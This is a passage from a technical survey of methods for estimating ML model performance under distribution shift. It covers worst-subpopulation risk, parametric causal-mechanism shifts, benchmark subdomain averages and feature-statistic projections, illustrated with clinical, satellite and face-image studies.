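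As in Li and colleagues' method, the evaluator looks for the worst subpopulation of a given size. Let h(M, K), a number between 0 and 1, be the fraction of the cases with given values of M and K that go into the subpopulation. A subpopulation of size α only needs h to average α over all the data. Subbaswamy and colleagues require more:

E_P[h(M, K) | K] = α for every value of K

The selection must therefore take the same fraction of 40-year-olds as of 80-year-olds. By Bayes' rule, the share of the subpopulation with a given value of K is P(K) × E_P[h | K] / α. The constraint sets E_P[h | K] equal to α, so this share is P(K). Because age is part of K, the age distribution cannot change.

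A small invented example shows the effect. Half of a hospital's patients are over 65.

| Patients | Share of all patients | Model's error |
|---|---|---|
| 65 or under, tested | 10% | 10% |
| 65 or under, not tested | 40% | 2% |
| Over 65, tested | 20% | 20% |
| Over 65, not tested | 30% | 12% |

The average error is 9.4%. If the selection can use both age and testing freely, the worst half of the patients is simply everyone over 65. If age is fixed, the selection must take half of each age group, starting with the patients who were tested:

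| Population | Over 65 | Tested | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| All patients | 50% | 30% | 9.4% |
| Worst half, age free to change | 100% | 40% | 15.2% |
| Worst half, age fixed | 50% | 60% | 11.8% |

The 15.2% mostly reflects an older population. The 11.8% is the model's error if doctors order twice as many tests for the same patients. The calculation replaces the single cutoff η with a separate cutoff for each value of K, here 2% for the younger patients and 12% for the older ones.

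The evaluator can interpret the result as the effect of a new policy only if K also includes everything that influences both the decision to test and the outcomes that follow. Suppose doctors order a test when a patient looks unwell, but nobody records how the patient looks. A hospital that tests more widely would then test healthier patients, and reweighting patients tested at the first hospital would give the wrong estimate of the model's error at the second.

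*Scoping review of methodology for aiding generalisability and transportability* (2024) lists two assumptions behind the method. The evaluator must have sorted the variables correctly into fixed and changeable ones, and the worst subpopulation must represent a shift that could happen. The constraint doesn't guarantee the second assumption. For example, a policy of testing only healthy patients meets the constraint because it leaves the patients unchanged, but it is absurdly unrealistic.

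### Warfarin, satellite images and sepsis

Li and colleagues first presented their method at a conference in 2021, the same year Subbaswamy and colleagues published theirs. Both methods use a second model to estimate the conditional risk, but the groups disagree about how to correct for that model's errors. In the early applications, researchers compared trained models, and in two cases they checked the results against data from a later period or another hospital.

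The warfarin study used records of 4,788 patients for whom doctors had found the best dose by trial and error. The right dose can differ tenfold between patients, and a wrong one can have serious side effects. An earlier consortium had found that a linear model predicted the dose better on average than more complex models. Li and colleagues tested whether the linear model also predicted well on the worst subpopulations. They compared it with ridge regression (a linear model with a penalty on large coefficients), random forests and XGBoost (a method based on decision trees). Z contained every feature in the data, including the genetic markers.

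The four models performed about equally well at every subpopulation size tested, down to 5%. This supports choosing the simplest, the linear model. But all four did much worse on small subpopulations, with a loss at α = 5% up to six times the average. The loss was the squared error in the square root of the dose, so a sixfold increase means a typical error on that scale was about 2.4 times as large. It also means that 5% of the patients accounted for up to 30% of the total loss.

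This study had no later or outside data to check the estimates against. When Z includes every feature, it's also hard to say who the worst 5% are, because they could be any mixture of ages, genes and illnesses for which the second model predicts a high loss.

The satellite study did have later data. Its models assigned each image to one of 62 types of building or land use. Li and colleagues took four models trained on images from 2003–2013, estimated their worst-case loss on 11,483 other images from the same years, and then tested them on 22,108 images from 2016–2018.

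Two of the models were DenseNets, a standard type of image network. One was trained in the ordinary way, and the other with invariant training, which discourages the model from relying on features whose relation to the label differs between domains. The third was a Dual Path Network, and the fourth was based on CLIP, a model that OpenAI had trained on 400 million pairs of images and text.

| Model | Accuracy, 2003–2013 | Loss, 2003–2013 | Accuracy, 2016–2018 | Loss, 2016–2018 | Accuracy, Africa, 2016–2018 | Loss, Africa, 2016–2018 |
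|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-based | 61% | 2.78 | 56% | 2.84 | 38% | 3.08 |
| DenseNet, ordinary training | 61% | 2.78 | 53% | 3.50 | 33% | 5.41 |
| DenseNet, invariant training | 59% | 2.44 | 51% | 2.94 | 31% | 4.46 |
| Dual Path Network | 61% | 2.75 | 53% | 3.55 | 31% | 5.61 |

On the older images, three of the models had the same accuracy, and the DenseNet with invariant training had the lowest average loss. But the CLIP-based model did best in the worst-case analysis. When Z contained the images' metadata, such as location and cloud cover, the other models had substantially higher worst-case losses than it did, and the gap grew as the subpopulations became smaller. Adding the true land-use type to Z significantly increased the worst-case loss.

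The CLIP-based model was indeed best on the later images, by both accuracy and loss. The order of the other three depends on the measure. The DenseNet with invariant training came second by loss, only 0.10 behind the CLIP-based model, but last by accuracy. The loss is cross-entropy, which is especially high when a model gives the correct answer a very low probability. In Africa, the ordinary DenseNet was only five percentage points less accurate than the CLIP-based model, but its loss was 76% higher, so its mistakes were probably much more confident.

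This is encouraging, but it is one correct choice among four models. Li and colleagues included the CLIP-based model because earlier work had found it robust, so a well-informed engineer might have chosen it without the analysis. The older data also contain no images from 2016 or later. Although the choice of the best model carried over to new images, the study doesn't show that the worst-case figure was a valid limit on the later loss.

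In the sepsis study, Subbaswamy and colleagues used records of 278,947 emergency department visits to one hospital over four years. Sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, occurred in 2.1% of them. They trained two random forests on 17 features, one in the ordinary way and one with a method meant to make it robust to changes in test ordering. They evaluated both on 10,000 held-out patients, keeping demographics and disease status fixed and letting the test orders shift.

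A second hospital in the same network had similar patients but ordered the test for 23% of them, compared with 11% at the first. In the first hospital's data, the ordering rate reached 23% in the worst subpopulation of size 0.39. The ordinary model's estimated accuracy on that subpopulation was close to its actual accuracy at the second hospital, which was well inside the 95% confidence interval.

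However, Subbaswamy and colleagues used the second hospital's ordering rate to choose the size of 0.39. Someone with data from only the first hospital would have had a curve of accuracies without knowing which point applied. The check shows that the curve estimated accuracy well once the size of the shift was known, at least for this pair of hospitals.

The close agreement is a little surprising, because a worst case should usually be worse than what happens. Matching the second hospital's ordering rate doesn't mean matching its choice of patients to test, and its doctors had no reason to choose the patients on whom the model did worst. High accuracy is also easy to achieve when a disease is rare. At a prevalence of 2.1%, a model that never predicted sepsis would be right 97.9% of the time, and this is true in every subpopulation the method considers because it keeps disease status fixed.

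On the same curves, the robust model's advantage over the ordinary one grew as the subpopulations shrank, and was statistically significant at sizes of 0.1 and below. On every one of its worst subpopulations, the ordinary model still beat qSOFA, a simple warning score that hospitals already use. Test orders were less closely related to sepsis in the smaller subpopulations, so Subbaswamy and colleagues concluded that the model would do worse at hospitals that test widely instead of selectively. But even doubling the ordering rate reduced its accuracy only slightly.

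### Describing the worst subpopulation

The sepsis result is easy to describe because only one variable could shift. When Z contains dozens of attributes, the worst subpopulation is the set of cases whose predicted loss exceeds a cutoff, which can be hard to describe. *A data-driven framework for identifying patient subgroups* (Subbaswamy, Sahiner and colleagues, 2024) therefore adds a second step that looks for short descriptions of the patients in that set.

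The framework, called AFISP, was tested on a model that predicts which hospital patients will deteriorate. The data covered 60,998 admissions to five hospitals, and Z contained 91 features, mostly other illnesses. The performance measure was AUROC, the probability that the model gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen patient who deteriorated than to one who did not. AUROC was 0.986 overall and 0.919 in the worst 5% of the data. The lowest acceptable value was set at 0.944, the performance of a simpler baseline model. The worst-case curve crossed this value at a subpopulation size of about 10%, which is in effect the model's alpha-star.

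A rule-learning algorithm then searched the worst 10% for descriptions that used at most three features. It found 13 subgroups with significantly poor performance. The model performed worst on patients with both anemia and a nonspecific lung disease, with an AUROC of 0.81. Nine of the 13 descriptions combined two or more features, so checking one feature at a time would have missed them. Adding training data from the worst subgroup improved the model's performance on that subgroup and overall.

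An exhaustive search through 34,716 combinations of up to two features found 748 poorly performing subgroups, including all 13. Most of the 748 were similar to at least one of the 13, so the shorter list seems to be a reasonable but incomplete summary. The alpha-star of 10% is only approximate, because AFISP selects the patients with the highest expected loss and then calculates their AUROC, which depends on comparisons between patients and is not an average of individual losses. A different 10% of the patients could have a lower AUROC.

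### Whether a benchmark's average represents its subdomains

Researchers have recently raised a similar question about language model benchmarks, the standard question sets that developers use to compare models. A benchmark score is an average over questions, so it depends on how many questions cover each subject. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) labels the questions in 54 benchmarks by attributes such as subject, skill and cultural setting. Three benchmarks that people use to summarize general ability have quite different contents. Questions about the humanities and social sciences make up 25.5% of Chatbot Arena but more than half of both MMLU and MixEval.

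The mix of subjects in a test affects which model looks better. Among 15 models with downloadable weights, 29.5% of pairs changed order between science questions and questions about art and sports. For pairs of models with similar overall scores, the median gap was 1.24 percentage points overall but 4.70 points within the average subject. In repeated samples of 1,000 English questions drawn according to four different mixes, a typical model's average accuracy varied by 3.39 points across the mixes. The largest change over all possible mixes of subjects would be at least that big. The subject labels come from a model that is right about 87% of the time, and its mistakes would probably make the differences between subjects look smaller.

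In *The Flaw of Averages*, Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025) propose a single number, Harmony, to measure how well a benchmark's average represents its subdomains. For their main results, they group questions by the similarity of a model's predicted probabilities rather than by subject, and then give each group a readable label. The attribute defining the subdomains therefore comes from the model being tested, which makes it harder to interpret than a subject chosen in advance. A fixed grouping based on the questions' text gave similar scores (correlation 0.90).

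To calculate Harmony, they give each subdomain i a mass that depends on its share of the questions wᵢ and on how far its accuracy aᵢ is from the benchmark average ā:

pᵢ ∝ wᵢ × exp(−((aᵢ − ā) / b)²)

The bandwidth b sets how quickly the mass falls with distance and depends on how much the accuracies vary. Harmony is the entropy of these masses divided by log k, its largest possible value for k subdomains. It is 1 when all the masses are equal and close to 0 when one subdomain has nearly all the mass.

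In the running example, the first model is 95% accurate in a group that makes up 80% of the data and 70% accurate in the other 20%, and its Harmony is 0.39. The second model is 89% accurate in both groups, so its average accuracy is exactly right for each, but its Harmony is only 0.72 because the groups differ in size. Harmony therefore depends on both uneven performance and uneven group sizes. It also treats an unusually easy subdomain the same as an unusually hard one at the same distance from the average. Worst-subpopulation risk responds only to the hard one, which is usually the one that someone deciding whether to use a model needs to know about.

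Uzunoğlu and colleagues calculated Harmony for 19 multiple-choice benchmarks and 36 models. They then removed questions that were very similar to others, which usually raised Harmony. Accuracy changed little on benchmarks with high Harmony, such as the reading test BoolQ, but often changed significantly on those with low Harmony, such as PubMedQA, which covers medical research. They had removed more questions from the low-Harmony benchmarks, but the pattern was the same when they removed an equal fraction from each. The number of near-duplicate questions that designers happen to include therefore affects scores more on low-Harmony benchmarks.

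The college physics section of MMLU shows how an average can hide a reversal. The larger of two Qwen3 models scored 69.6% overall and the smaller 58.8%, but the smaller one did better on special relativity (71.4% against 57.1%) and electromagnetism (83.3% against 66.7%). These percentages match 5 and 4 correct answers out of 7, and 5 and 4 out of 6, so each reversal may be a difference of one question. An evaluator who divides a benchmark finely enough can find some subdomain where a good model seems to do badly.

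*Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models* (2025) scored models on how often they responded safely in ten areas. The six best models all averaged above 83%, but none responded safely in more than half of the tests on privacy and impersonation. If each area makes up a tenth of requests, each of these models has an average risk below 17% but a worst-subpopulation risk of at least 50% at α = 0.1. The worst-subpopulation risk would be much more informative for a company planning to use one of them in a service that handles personal data.

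Other evaluations can select any individual cases. *SHARP* (2026), a method for measuring social harms from language models, reports the average risk over the worst 5% of prompts. This is also a conditional value-at-risk, but those prompts need not have anything in common. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (2025) shows that removing selected comparisons, as little as 0.003% of the total, can change which model comes first on popular platforms that rank models by people's or AI judges' preferences between pairs of responses. This sensitivity is a good reason not to take a narrow lead seriously, but it doesn't show which model would be better for legal questions or for requests in Korean.

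## The case for parametric shifts in named mechanisms

Choosing which attributes may change specifies little about how they change. A hospital that plans to cut laboratory testing needs to know how its diagnostic model will perform after the cut, which can't be learned from the model's performance on the 20% of patients for whom it does worst. Thams and colleagues therefore define a shift as a bounded change to one or more stated mechanisms, such as the rule by which doctors order tests. An evaluator can then describe the worst case as a concrete change in the world. In one of their simulations, it is a drop of 20 percentage points in the share of patients for whom doctors order tests, which lowers the model's accuracy from 75% to 69%.

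Shen, Bühlmann and Taeb (2023), in *Causality-oriented robustness*, make the argument geometrically. Suppose hospitals differ mainly in one direction, such as how much they test. A distance-based set wide enough to contain the furthest hospital also contains distributions just as far away in every other direction. Their work concerns training, but the argument applies equally to evaluation.

### Adding a number to the log-odds

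A mechanism here is a conditional distribution P(W | Z), describing how a variable W depends on other variables Z. For test ordering, W is whether the test is ordered and Z is the patient's age and disease status. The joint distribution is a product of these conditional distributions, as in Subbaswamy and colleagues' method. Here, though, the evaluator can change several of them at once, such as the distribution of patients' ages and the testing policy.

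Each mechanism that changes must belong to a conditional exponential family, which means that it can be written as

P(W | Z) = g(W) × exp(η(Z) T(W) − h(η(Z)))

The natural parameter η(Z) controls the distribution of W among cases with a given Z. T(W) is the feature of W that η acts on, g is a fixed baseline, and h makes the probabilities add up to 1. If W is a yes-or-no variable, T(W) is W itself and η is the log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability of a yes. The formula lets p depend on Z in any way, so the requirement excludes no distribution of a yes-or-no variable. It does exclude some distributions of measurements, but normal, Poisson and gamma distributions qualify.

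A parametric shift adds a function s(Z; δ) to the natural parameter:

η_δ(Z) = η(Z) + s(Z; δ), with s(Z; 0) = 0

The simplest choice is s = δ, which raises or lowers every patient's log-odds of being tested by the same amount. Using one value of δ for healthy patients and another for sick ones lets the two testing rates change separately. The new policy may also depend on a variable the old one ignored, such as the patient's sex, as long as ordering the test doesn't affect that variable. Only the change has to be simple, so the existing policy can be arbitrarily complex.

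Log-odds put changes in common and rare events on a comparable scale, though they are an awkward unit for a hospital manager. Adding 10 percentage points to a probability of 60% is a moderate change, but adding them to a probability of 1 in 10,000 makes the event about a thousand times as common. Adding 1 to the log-odds raises the 60% to about 80% and the 1 in 10,000 to about 2.7 in 10,000. Thams and colleagues prove that, for a uniform shift in a yes-or-no variable, each achievable overall rate corresponds to exactly one value of δ. The manager can therefore state the limit as a testing rate, and software can convert it to δ.

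The weight of each case under the shift is the ratio of the new density to the old:

w_δ = exp(s(Z; δ) T(W) + h(η(Z)) − h(η(Z) + s(Z; δ)))

This is always positive and finite, so the shifted population contains the same kinds of case as the data, in different proportions.

In the running example, let W be 1 for patients in group B and 0 for those in group A. Group B's share is 20%, so its log-odds are ln(0.2 / 0.8) = −1.386. Adding 1 gives −0.386, which is a share of 40.5%. Patients in group B now have a weight of 2.02 and those in group A a weight of 0.74, and the error is

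0.595 × 5% + 0.405 × 30% = 15.1%

The KL divergence of this population from the data is 0.11. An unrestricted set with the same budget gave a worst-case error of 26.5%.

The 11-point gap comes from the error rates within the groups, which rise in the worst unrestricted population but stay the same under the parametric shift. The 15.1% figure is the better forecast if only the mix of patients changes, but it is far too optimistic if the new clinic also has different equipment. The advantage of the parametric set is that someone who knows the clinic can check the assumption that only the mix changes.

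### Finding the worst shift

An evaluator can try many values of δ when it is a single parameter, but with dozens of parameters the reweighted loss may have many separate peaks, and in general there is no known efficient way to find the highest. Thams and colleagues replace the loss with a quadratic approximation around the original data, which can be maximized reliably.

Take one shifting variable and s = δ. The loss under the shift is E_P[w_δ ℓ], so its slope depends on how the weights change as δ moves away from zero. A standard property of exponential families is that the derivative of h is the average of T(W) given Z. The slope of each weight at δ = 0 is therefore

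ε = T(W) − E_P[T(W) | Z]

For test ordering, ε is the difference between whether the patient had a test and the probability of a test for patients like that one. Multiplying by the loss and averaging gives the slope of the expected loss, and differentiating the weights again gives its curvature:

G = E_P[ε ℓ] = E_P[cov(ℓ, T(W) | Z)]

H = E_P[(ε² − var(T(W) | Z)) ℓ] = E_P[cov(ℓ, ε² | Z)]

The approximation is then

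E_δ[ℓ] ≈ E_P[ℓ] + Gδ + ½Hδ²

G is positive if, among patients of the same age and disease status, the model does worse on those who had a test. To estimate it, the evaluator fits one model to predict the loss from Z and another to predict T(W) from Z, then averages the product of their residuals. H is the same average with the second residual squared. The calculation doesn't use the weights, which can become extremely variable when a continuous measurement shifts.

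For group B's share, G = 0.25 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.04 and H = 0.024. At δ = 1, the approximate error is 10% + 4% + 1.2% = 15.2%, and the exact error is 15.1%. At δ = 3, the approximate error is 32.8%, and the exact error is 25.8%. An error of 32.8% is impossible because the error would be 30% even if everyone were in group B.

When several parameters can change, G becomes a vector and H a matrix, and the evaluator solves

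maximize Gᵀδ + ½δᵀHδ subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ λ

The budget λ limits the length of the vector of shifts. This surface can also have more than one peak, but maximizing a quadratic function under a single quadratic constraint is a trust-region problem, and solvers can find the global maximum in polynomial time. If the best shift uses the whole budget, it satisfies (μI − H)δ = G for some multiplier μ large enough that μI − H has no negative eigenvalues. Apart from degenerate cases, the task reduces to finding μ, much as the KL and Wasserstein problems reduce to finding λ in their duals. The evaluator can also use an ellipsoidal limit to allow larger shifts in some mechanisms than in others.

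For one shifting variable with s = δ, Thams and colleagues prove that the approximation's error is at most ½‖δ‖² times the largest change in H along the path from the original distribution to the shifted one. (If H is a matrix, the size of a change is its largest absolute eigenvalue.) In the running example, H falls from 0.024 to 0.0115 between δ = 0 and δ = 1, so the bound is 0.6 percentage points, while the actual error is less than 0.1. At δ = 3 the bound is 21.6 points and the actual error is 7. The approximation is exact for some linear models with squared-error loss, because there the loss is a quadratic function of the shift. For other models the bound is harder to use, because it requires estimating covariances in populations the evaluator has never observed.

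### How a bound can change the choice of model

Some researchers would avoid the problem by training a model that ignores anything a new testing policy could affect. Thams and colleagues compare such a model, which predicts disease from age alone, with one that also uses whether a test was ordered and its result. In their simulation, the age-only model has the same loss at every testing rate.

Although the age-only model is more stable, the full model has a lower loss over a wide range of testing rates. The age-only model does better only when testing falls substantially. If the log-odds can move by at most 1.5 in either direction, the full model has the lower worst-case loss. An evaluator who allowed arbitrarily large cuts in testing would choose the age-only model instead. Shen and colleagues similarly criticize models that use only the causes of the outcome, because these models protect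 against arbitrarily strong interventions but perform poorly on data that have changed only moderately.

### Testing every healthy patient and no sick one

Thams and colleagues mainly criticize Subbaswamy and colleagues' conditional subpopulation method, which limits a change in testing policy only by setting a minimum size for the subpopulation.

The counterexample is a simulated hospital where half the patients are sick. Doctors order a test for 73% of the sick patients and 27% of the healthy ones. The model predicts that untested patients are healthy. For tested patients, it uses the result but leans towards predicting disease, because most tested patients in its training data were sick. Its accuracy is 75%.

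The worst subpopulation of size 0.2, with the proportion of sick patients held fixed, contains a fifth of the healthy patients and a fifth of the sick ones. Since 27% of the healthy patients had a test and 27% of the sick patients did not, there are enough of both to fill the subpopulation. The result is a hospital that tests every healthy patient and no sick one. This is the worst case at every size below about 0.27, even though a fifth of the data sounds like a reasonable size for a subpopulation.

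A parametric set without limits contains the same absurd policy. The difference is that the evaluator can rule it out by limiting how the policy changes. Thams and colleagues imagine an expert who looks at the worst policy, rejects it as unrealistic and tightens the limits:

| Limits on the shift | Worst policy | Model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Almost none | All healthy patients tested, no sick ones | 16% |
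| Extra change for sick patients of at most 1 in log-odds | Nobody tested | 50% |
| Same change for everyone, overall testing down by at most 20 points | 49% of sick and 11% of healthy patients tested | 69% |

Someone who prefers conditional subpopulations can fairly reply that the evaluator should choose a larger size. In this hospital, at any size above 0.54, even the worst policy tests sick patients more often than healthy ones. At a size of 0.8, it tests 66% of the sick and 34% of the healthy, and the accuracy is 69%, the same as in the last row of the table. The evaluator could also use a different budget or require that doctors test sick patients at least as often as healthy ones. With so few variables, the worst case is a linear program, and this requirement adds one constraint.

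The counterexample therefore counts against a careless choice of size more than against the method. Part of the objection still holds, because a minimum size limits the testing rates of sick and healthy patients separately. In this hospital, the worst case therefore always lowers one rate and raises the other, and cannot by itself represent a budget cut that reduces testing for everyone. Thams and colleagues describe the two approaches as complementary, which seems right. A size is easier to state when nobody knows how the policy might change, but a parametric shift is more informative if that is known.

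Tightening the limits after seeing the results can let a developer who wants approval keep rejecting policies until the worst-case accuracy is good enough. The model in the table is the same in every row, and its worst-case accuracy rises from 16% to 69% only because the expert kept rejecting policies. The final number is more credible if the experts set their limits before they see the losses, or at least record what they excluded and why.

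### An experiment with face images

In 2022, Thams and colleagues tested the second-order method on a classifier that predicted gender from images of faces. They needed to know the true accuracy after each shift, so they used artificial images. They specified probabilities for nine yes-or-no attributes, such as being bald, wearing lipstick or smiling, and used an image generator to produce matching faces. The classifier was a ResNet-50, a standard image network at the time, whose final layer they trained on 12,000 of these images.

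Every attribute except gender could shift, separately for each combination of the attributes it depended on. Baldness, for example, had four parameters, one for each combination of gender and age group. There were 31 parameters in all, and the vector of parameters could have a length of at most 2. The researchers drew 100 validation sets of 1,000 images and searched each for the worst shift, first using the quadratic approximation and then using a general-purpose optimizer to maximize the reweighted loss directly. They then generated new images under each shift to measure the model's accuracy.

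The original accuracy was 91.2%. It fell to an average of 87.4% under the shifts found with the approximation and 88.9% under those found by directly optimizing the reweighted loss. The approximation found the more damaging shift in 96 of the 100 simulations and took an average of 0.01 seconds, compared with 2.14 seconds for direct optimization. Direct optimization also overestimated the damage from its shifts, predicting an accuracy of 82.1% when the actual accuracy was 88.9%. Thams and colleagues suspect that it selected shifts whose estimated loss was high by chance.

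For the shift with the median accuracy, the five largest changes were:

| Attribute and group | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Bald, older women | 4.7% | 10.9% |
| Bald, younger men | 37.8% | 21.4% |
| Bald, older men | 62.2% | 45.5% |
| Lipstick, younger women | 92.4% | 86.8% |
| Lipstick, older women | 95.3% | 92.1% |

All five weaken the link between an attribute and gender, and the three for baldness account for almost half of the squared length of the shift. The classifier evidently relied on baldness and lipstick. An engineer could respond by collecting more images of bald women and of women without lipstick. The parametric approach is useful here because it gives the worst case as a short list of changes, each with a size. None of 400 random shifts of the same length did as much damage, although a random direction in 31 dimensions is a weak baseline.

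Larger budgets reveal where the approximation breaks down. This table gives averages for the shifts that it found:

| Limit on the length of the shift | True accuracy | Approximation's estimate | Reweighted estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 87.4% | 86.3% | 86.3% |
| 4 | 81.2% | 79.8% | 79.5% |
| 6 | 73.6% | 71.1% | 71.5% |
| 8 | 68.1% | 60.1% | 65.8% |
| 10 | 64.8% | 46.6% | 62.5% |

Up to a length of 6, the approximation finds damaging shifts and estimates their effect to within about 3 points. At greater lengths, it exaggerates the effect. Finding the shift with the approximation and then estimating the loss by reweighting works better, with an error of 1 to 2.5 points throughout. At lengths of 8 and 10, the direct search found more damaging shifts, with true accuracies of 67.0% and 59.6%, but it estimated those accuracies as 26.4% and 13.0%.

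The experiment fairly tests the computation, because the researchers knew the correct answer. But they invented the attribute probabilities, in which 62% of older men are bald, instead of measuring them in a real population, so the experiment doesn't test whether the set contains realistic shifts.

### What the evaluator has to know

The method works only with recorded attributes. It could not have covered the monitor problem in Butler and colleagues' sepsis example, because hospital records usually contain the monitor's reading but not the patient's true condition. Likewise, the face-image experiment can make bald women more common, but it cannot represent a new camera that changes how everyone looks in the images.

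The evaluator also has to name the right mechanism. Leest and colleagues show why with a model that predicts which users will leave a music streaming service. Recorded activity can fall because people listen less, or because a faulty database join replaces their activity with zeros. In a simulation of a real change in behavior, reweighting the old data estimated the model's F1 score (which combines precision and recall) with an average error of 0.01. In a simulation of the faulty join, the error was 0.16, worse than the 0.09 from assuming that nothing had changed. Reweighting had responded to the false zeros by giving extra weight to people who really were inactive, and those people were more likely to leave.

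Shifting a correctly named variable can still give a misleading result if Z leaves out one of its causes. In the earlier invented hospital, where half the patients are over 65, doubling the number of tests raised the model's error from 9.4% to 11.8% when the age distribution was fixed. If the evaluator shifts the overall testing rate without including age in Z, the calculation instead fixes the age distribution within the tested and untested groups. Two-thirds of the tested patients are over 65, so doubling the tests raises the calculated share of patients over 65 to 57% and the error to 12.5%, even though ordering more tests cannot change patients' ages. Thams and colleagues allow this kind of calculation when the causal structure is unknown, but warn against reading the result as the effect of a real policy change.

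### Extensions since 2025

Avery, Pendse and Jensen (2025), in *Evaluating and Learning Robust Bandit Policies Under Uncertain Causal Mechanisms*, apply the idea to systems that choose an action for each person, such as whether to prescribe a drug. They found that the quadratic method doesn't carry over to a new policy, because it would have to list every possible treatment for every combination of the variables that influence treatment. They instead write each variable as a linear equation in its causes, with a lower and an upper limit on each coefficient. An optimizer then looks for the coefficients within these limits that give the worst average outcome. To set the limits, they fit the equations separately to parts of the data, such as different cities, and take the smallest and largest value of each coefficient.

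They compared this with KL sets on simulated data and on data from a large Michigan experiment that mailed people letters encouraging them to vote. Their estimates were closer to the true worst case in both. The simulated comparison favors their method because the data came from linear equations with uncertain coefficients, so a KL set that also covers other changes is bound to look too cautious. In the voting data, the target was the worst city observed, which is a more independent standard, though the researchers had made up the cost of the letters in each city. The quadratic method could also be used when the policy being evaluated was the one that had collected the data. It did about as well as theirs on the voting data and somewhat worse on the simulated data.

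Avery and colleagues also tested what happens when the causal graph is wrong. As they rewired more of its connections at random, the estimates became more variable, because the effects of individual mistakes ranged from slight to large. An evaluator with the wrong graph won't know how much its mistakes matter.

*DeconDTN-Toolkit* (Tan, Sheng et al., 2026) provides a stress test for text classifiers trained on data from two sources. One example is a model that detects mentions of substance abuse in clinical notes from two sites. If one site originally selected notes that were likely to mention it, the model may learn to recognize that site's style and then overestimate substance abuse there once the site stops selecting notes this way. A single number controls the mechanism that shifts, which is the share of positive cases within each source. In training, 20% of the texts from one source and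 80% of those from the other were positive. The test sets ranged from a stronger imbalance in the same direction to an imbalance in the opposite direction, while each source and each label still made up half of the texts.

When the 20% and 80% were swapped, models trained in the ordinary way had a worst-group accuracy of 83% on drug abuse, 37% on hospital mortality and 51% on hate speech. Accuracy on the original mix did not reliably predict these results, even between training runs of the same model. The size of the shift was a reliable predictor, with a straight line explaining 86%, 94% and 97% of the variation in worst-group accuracy on the three datasets. Much of this linear fit follows from the design, because if a classifier's accuracy on each combination of source and label stays the same, its average accuracy is exactly linear in the shares, and over most of this range the shares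 are close to linear in the log-odds. The useful result is the slope, which measures how much the classifier relies on the source. Tan and colleagues studied only two sources and two labels at a time, and only models trained on an imbalance in one direction.

*PhysioTRACE* (2026) applies a similar test to models of physiological signals, but reweights the same held-out records instead of drawing new test sets. It compares performance when the link between a record's label and its origin is the same as in training, absent, or reversed. It then subtracts the sensitivity of a control classifier, so the remainder reflects what the main classifier learned from the link.

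*Counterfactual Marginalisation* (2026) uses a causal model to specify interventions on variables such as age or sex, and measures a medical model's average and worst-case behavior across those interventions. The causal model replaces arbitrary image transformations, so each change to an input corresponds to a stated change in the patient.

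## The case for moving chosen feature statistics

Parametric shifts suit an evaluator who knows a mechanism, such as how doctors decide which patients to test. But a hospital manager may know only that next year's patients will be about five years older on average. Some researchers therefore start from a change in a familiar statistic, such as average age, a quantile of income or the brightness of images. They find the distribution with the new value that is closest to the data, called the projection, and record how the model responds. Repeating this for a range of values gives a curve that the manager can read without knowing any causal structure.

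### Stress tests in finance

The approach comes from the stress tests that banks run on their portfolios. Breuer and Csiszár (2013), in *Systematic stress tests with entropic plausibility constraints*, point out that picking scenarios by hand may miss dangerous ones or include ones too implausible to matter. They instead search for the worst distribution within a given KL divergence of the estimated one.

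A tester who stresses only some risk factors also has to choose values for the others. Breuer, Jandačka and colleagues (2009), in *How to Find Plausible, Severe, and Useful Stress Scenarios*, showed that setting each remaining factor to its expected value given the stressed ones is the most plausible of the usual choices. *Generating Plausible Stress Scenarios via Large Deviations* (2026) derives plausibility from the baseline model, by looking for the configurations of risk factors under which a rare loss is most likely.

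### Reweighting to reach a new average

Bachoc, Gamboa and colleagues (2018), in *Entropic Variable Projection for Model Explainability and Interretability*, brought the KL version to machine learning as a way to explain a trained model. Let Xᵢ be the feature's value in example i and t the new average. As in the calculation of the s-value, the closest distribution has exponential weights:

wᵢ = exp(ξXᵢ) / Z(ξ), where Z(ξ) is the average of exp(ξXⱼ) over the data

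The number ξ makes the weighted average equal t. A computer finds it by minimizing ln Z(ξ) − ξt, a convex function with a single minimum. This works for any t strictly between the smallest and largest values in the data.

Suppose a third of a clinic's patients are 30, a third are 40 and a third are 50, and the manager wants to raise the average from 40 to 45. Each extra ten years of age multiplies a patient's weight by the same factor r, so the new shares are in the ratio 1, r and r². An average of 45 requires r² − r − 3 = 0, which gives r ≈ 2.30 and shares of about 12%, 27% and 62%. The KL divergence from the original age distribution is 0.20. A population with 25% aged 30 and 75% aged 50 also averages 45, but its divergence is 0.54.

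The closest distribution has a statistical justification. If a large random sample of the original patients happened to have an average age of 45, its age mix would almost certainly be close to these shares. But the average age at a real clinic doesn't rise by chance. A new care home nearby, for example, would add patients in their eighties and leave the rest as they were.

Every example keeps its label and its prediction, so the evaluator can calculate the new error rate without rerunning the model. If the model is wrong on 20% of the patients aged 30, 5% of those aged 40 and 20% of those aged 50, its error rises from 15% to 16%.

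Bachoc and colleagues tried this on the Adult Income data, where a model predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. For all three of their classifiers, increasing years of education and weekly working hours affected accuracy most, and longer hours made the prediction hardest. The method is also fast because it reuses predictions. Testing each of the 784 pixels in 10,000 images of handwritten digits took about 9 seconds. LIME and SHAP, two popular methods that explain individual predictions, took about 7 and 10 hours respectively to produce comparable averages. The method can also change a feature's variance, or the covariance of two features, while keeping their averages fixed.

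### Moving every example

Reweighting can't raise the average age in this clinic to 55, because none of its patients is over 50. Monteiro and Loubes move the examples instead, and look for the distribution with the required statistic that has the smallest average squared distance moved. Let Φ(x) be the statistic's value for a single example, such as one patient's age or one image's brightness. Their theorem says that the closest distribution moves each example y to

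T(y) = the x that minimizes ‖x − y‖² − λΦ(x)

with λ chosen so that Φ has the required average over the moved examples. The multiplier λ acts as a reward for raising the statistic, and each example moves until going further would cost more than the reward. The Wasserstein dual contains the same kind of search for each example, with the model's loss in place of Φ.

The answer is simple for an average. If Φ(x) is the patient's age x₁, setting the derivative to zero gives 2(x₁ − y₁) − λ = 0, so every age rises by λ/2 and no other feature changes. In the clinic, λ is 10, and the ages become 35, 45 and 55.

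| | Reweighting | Moving |
|---|---|---|
| Ages | 30, 40, 50 | 35, 45, 55 |
| Shares | 0.12, 0.27, 0.62 | One third each |
| Standard deviation (originally 8.2 years) | 6.9 years | 8.2 years |
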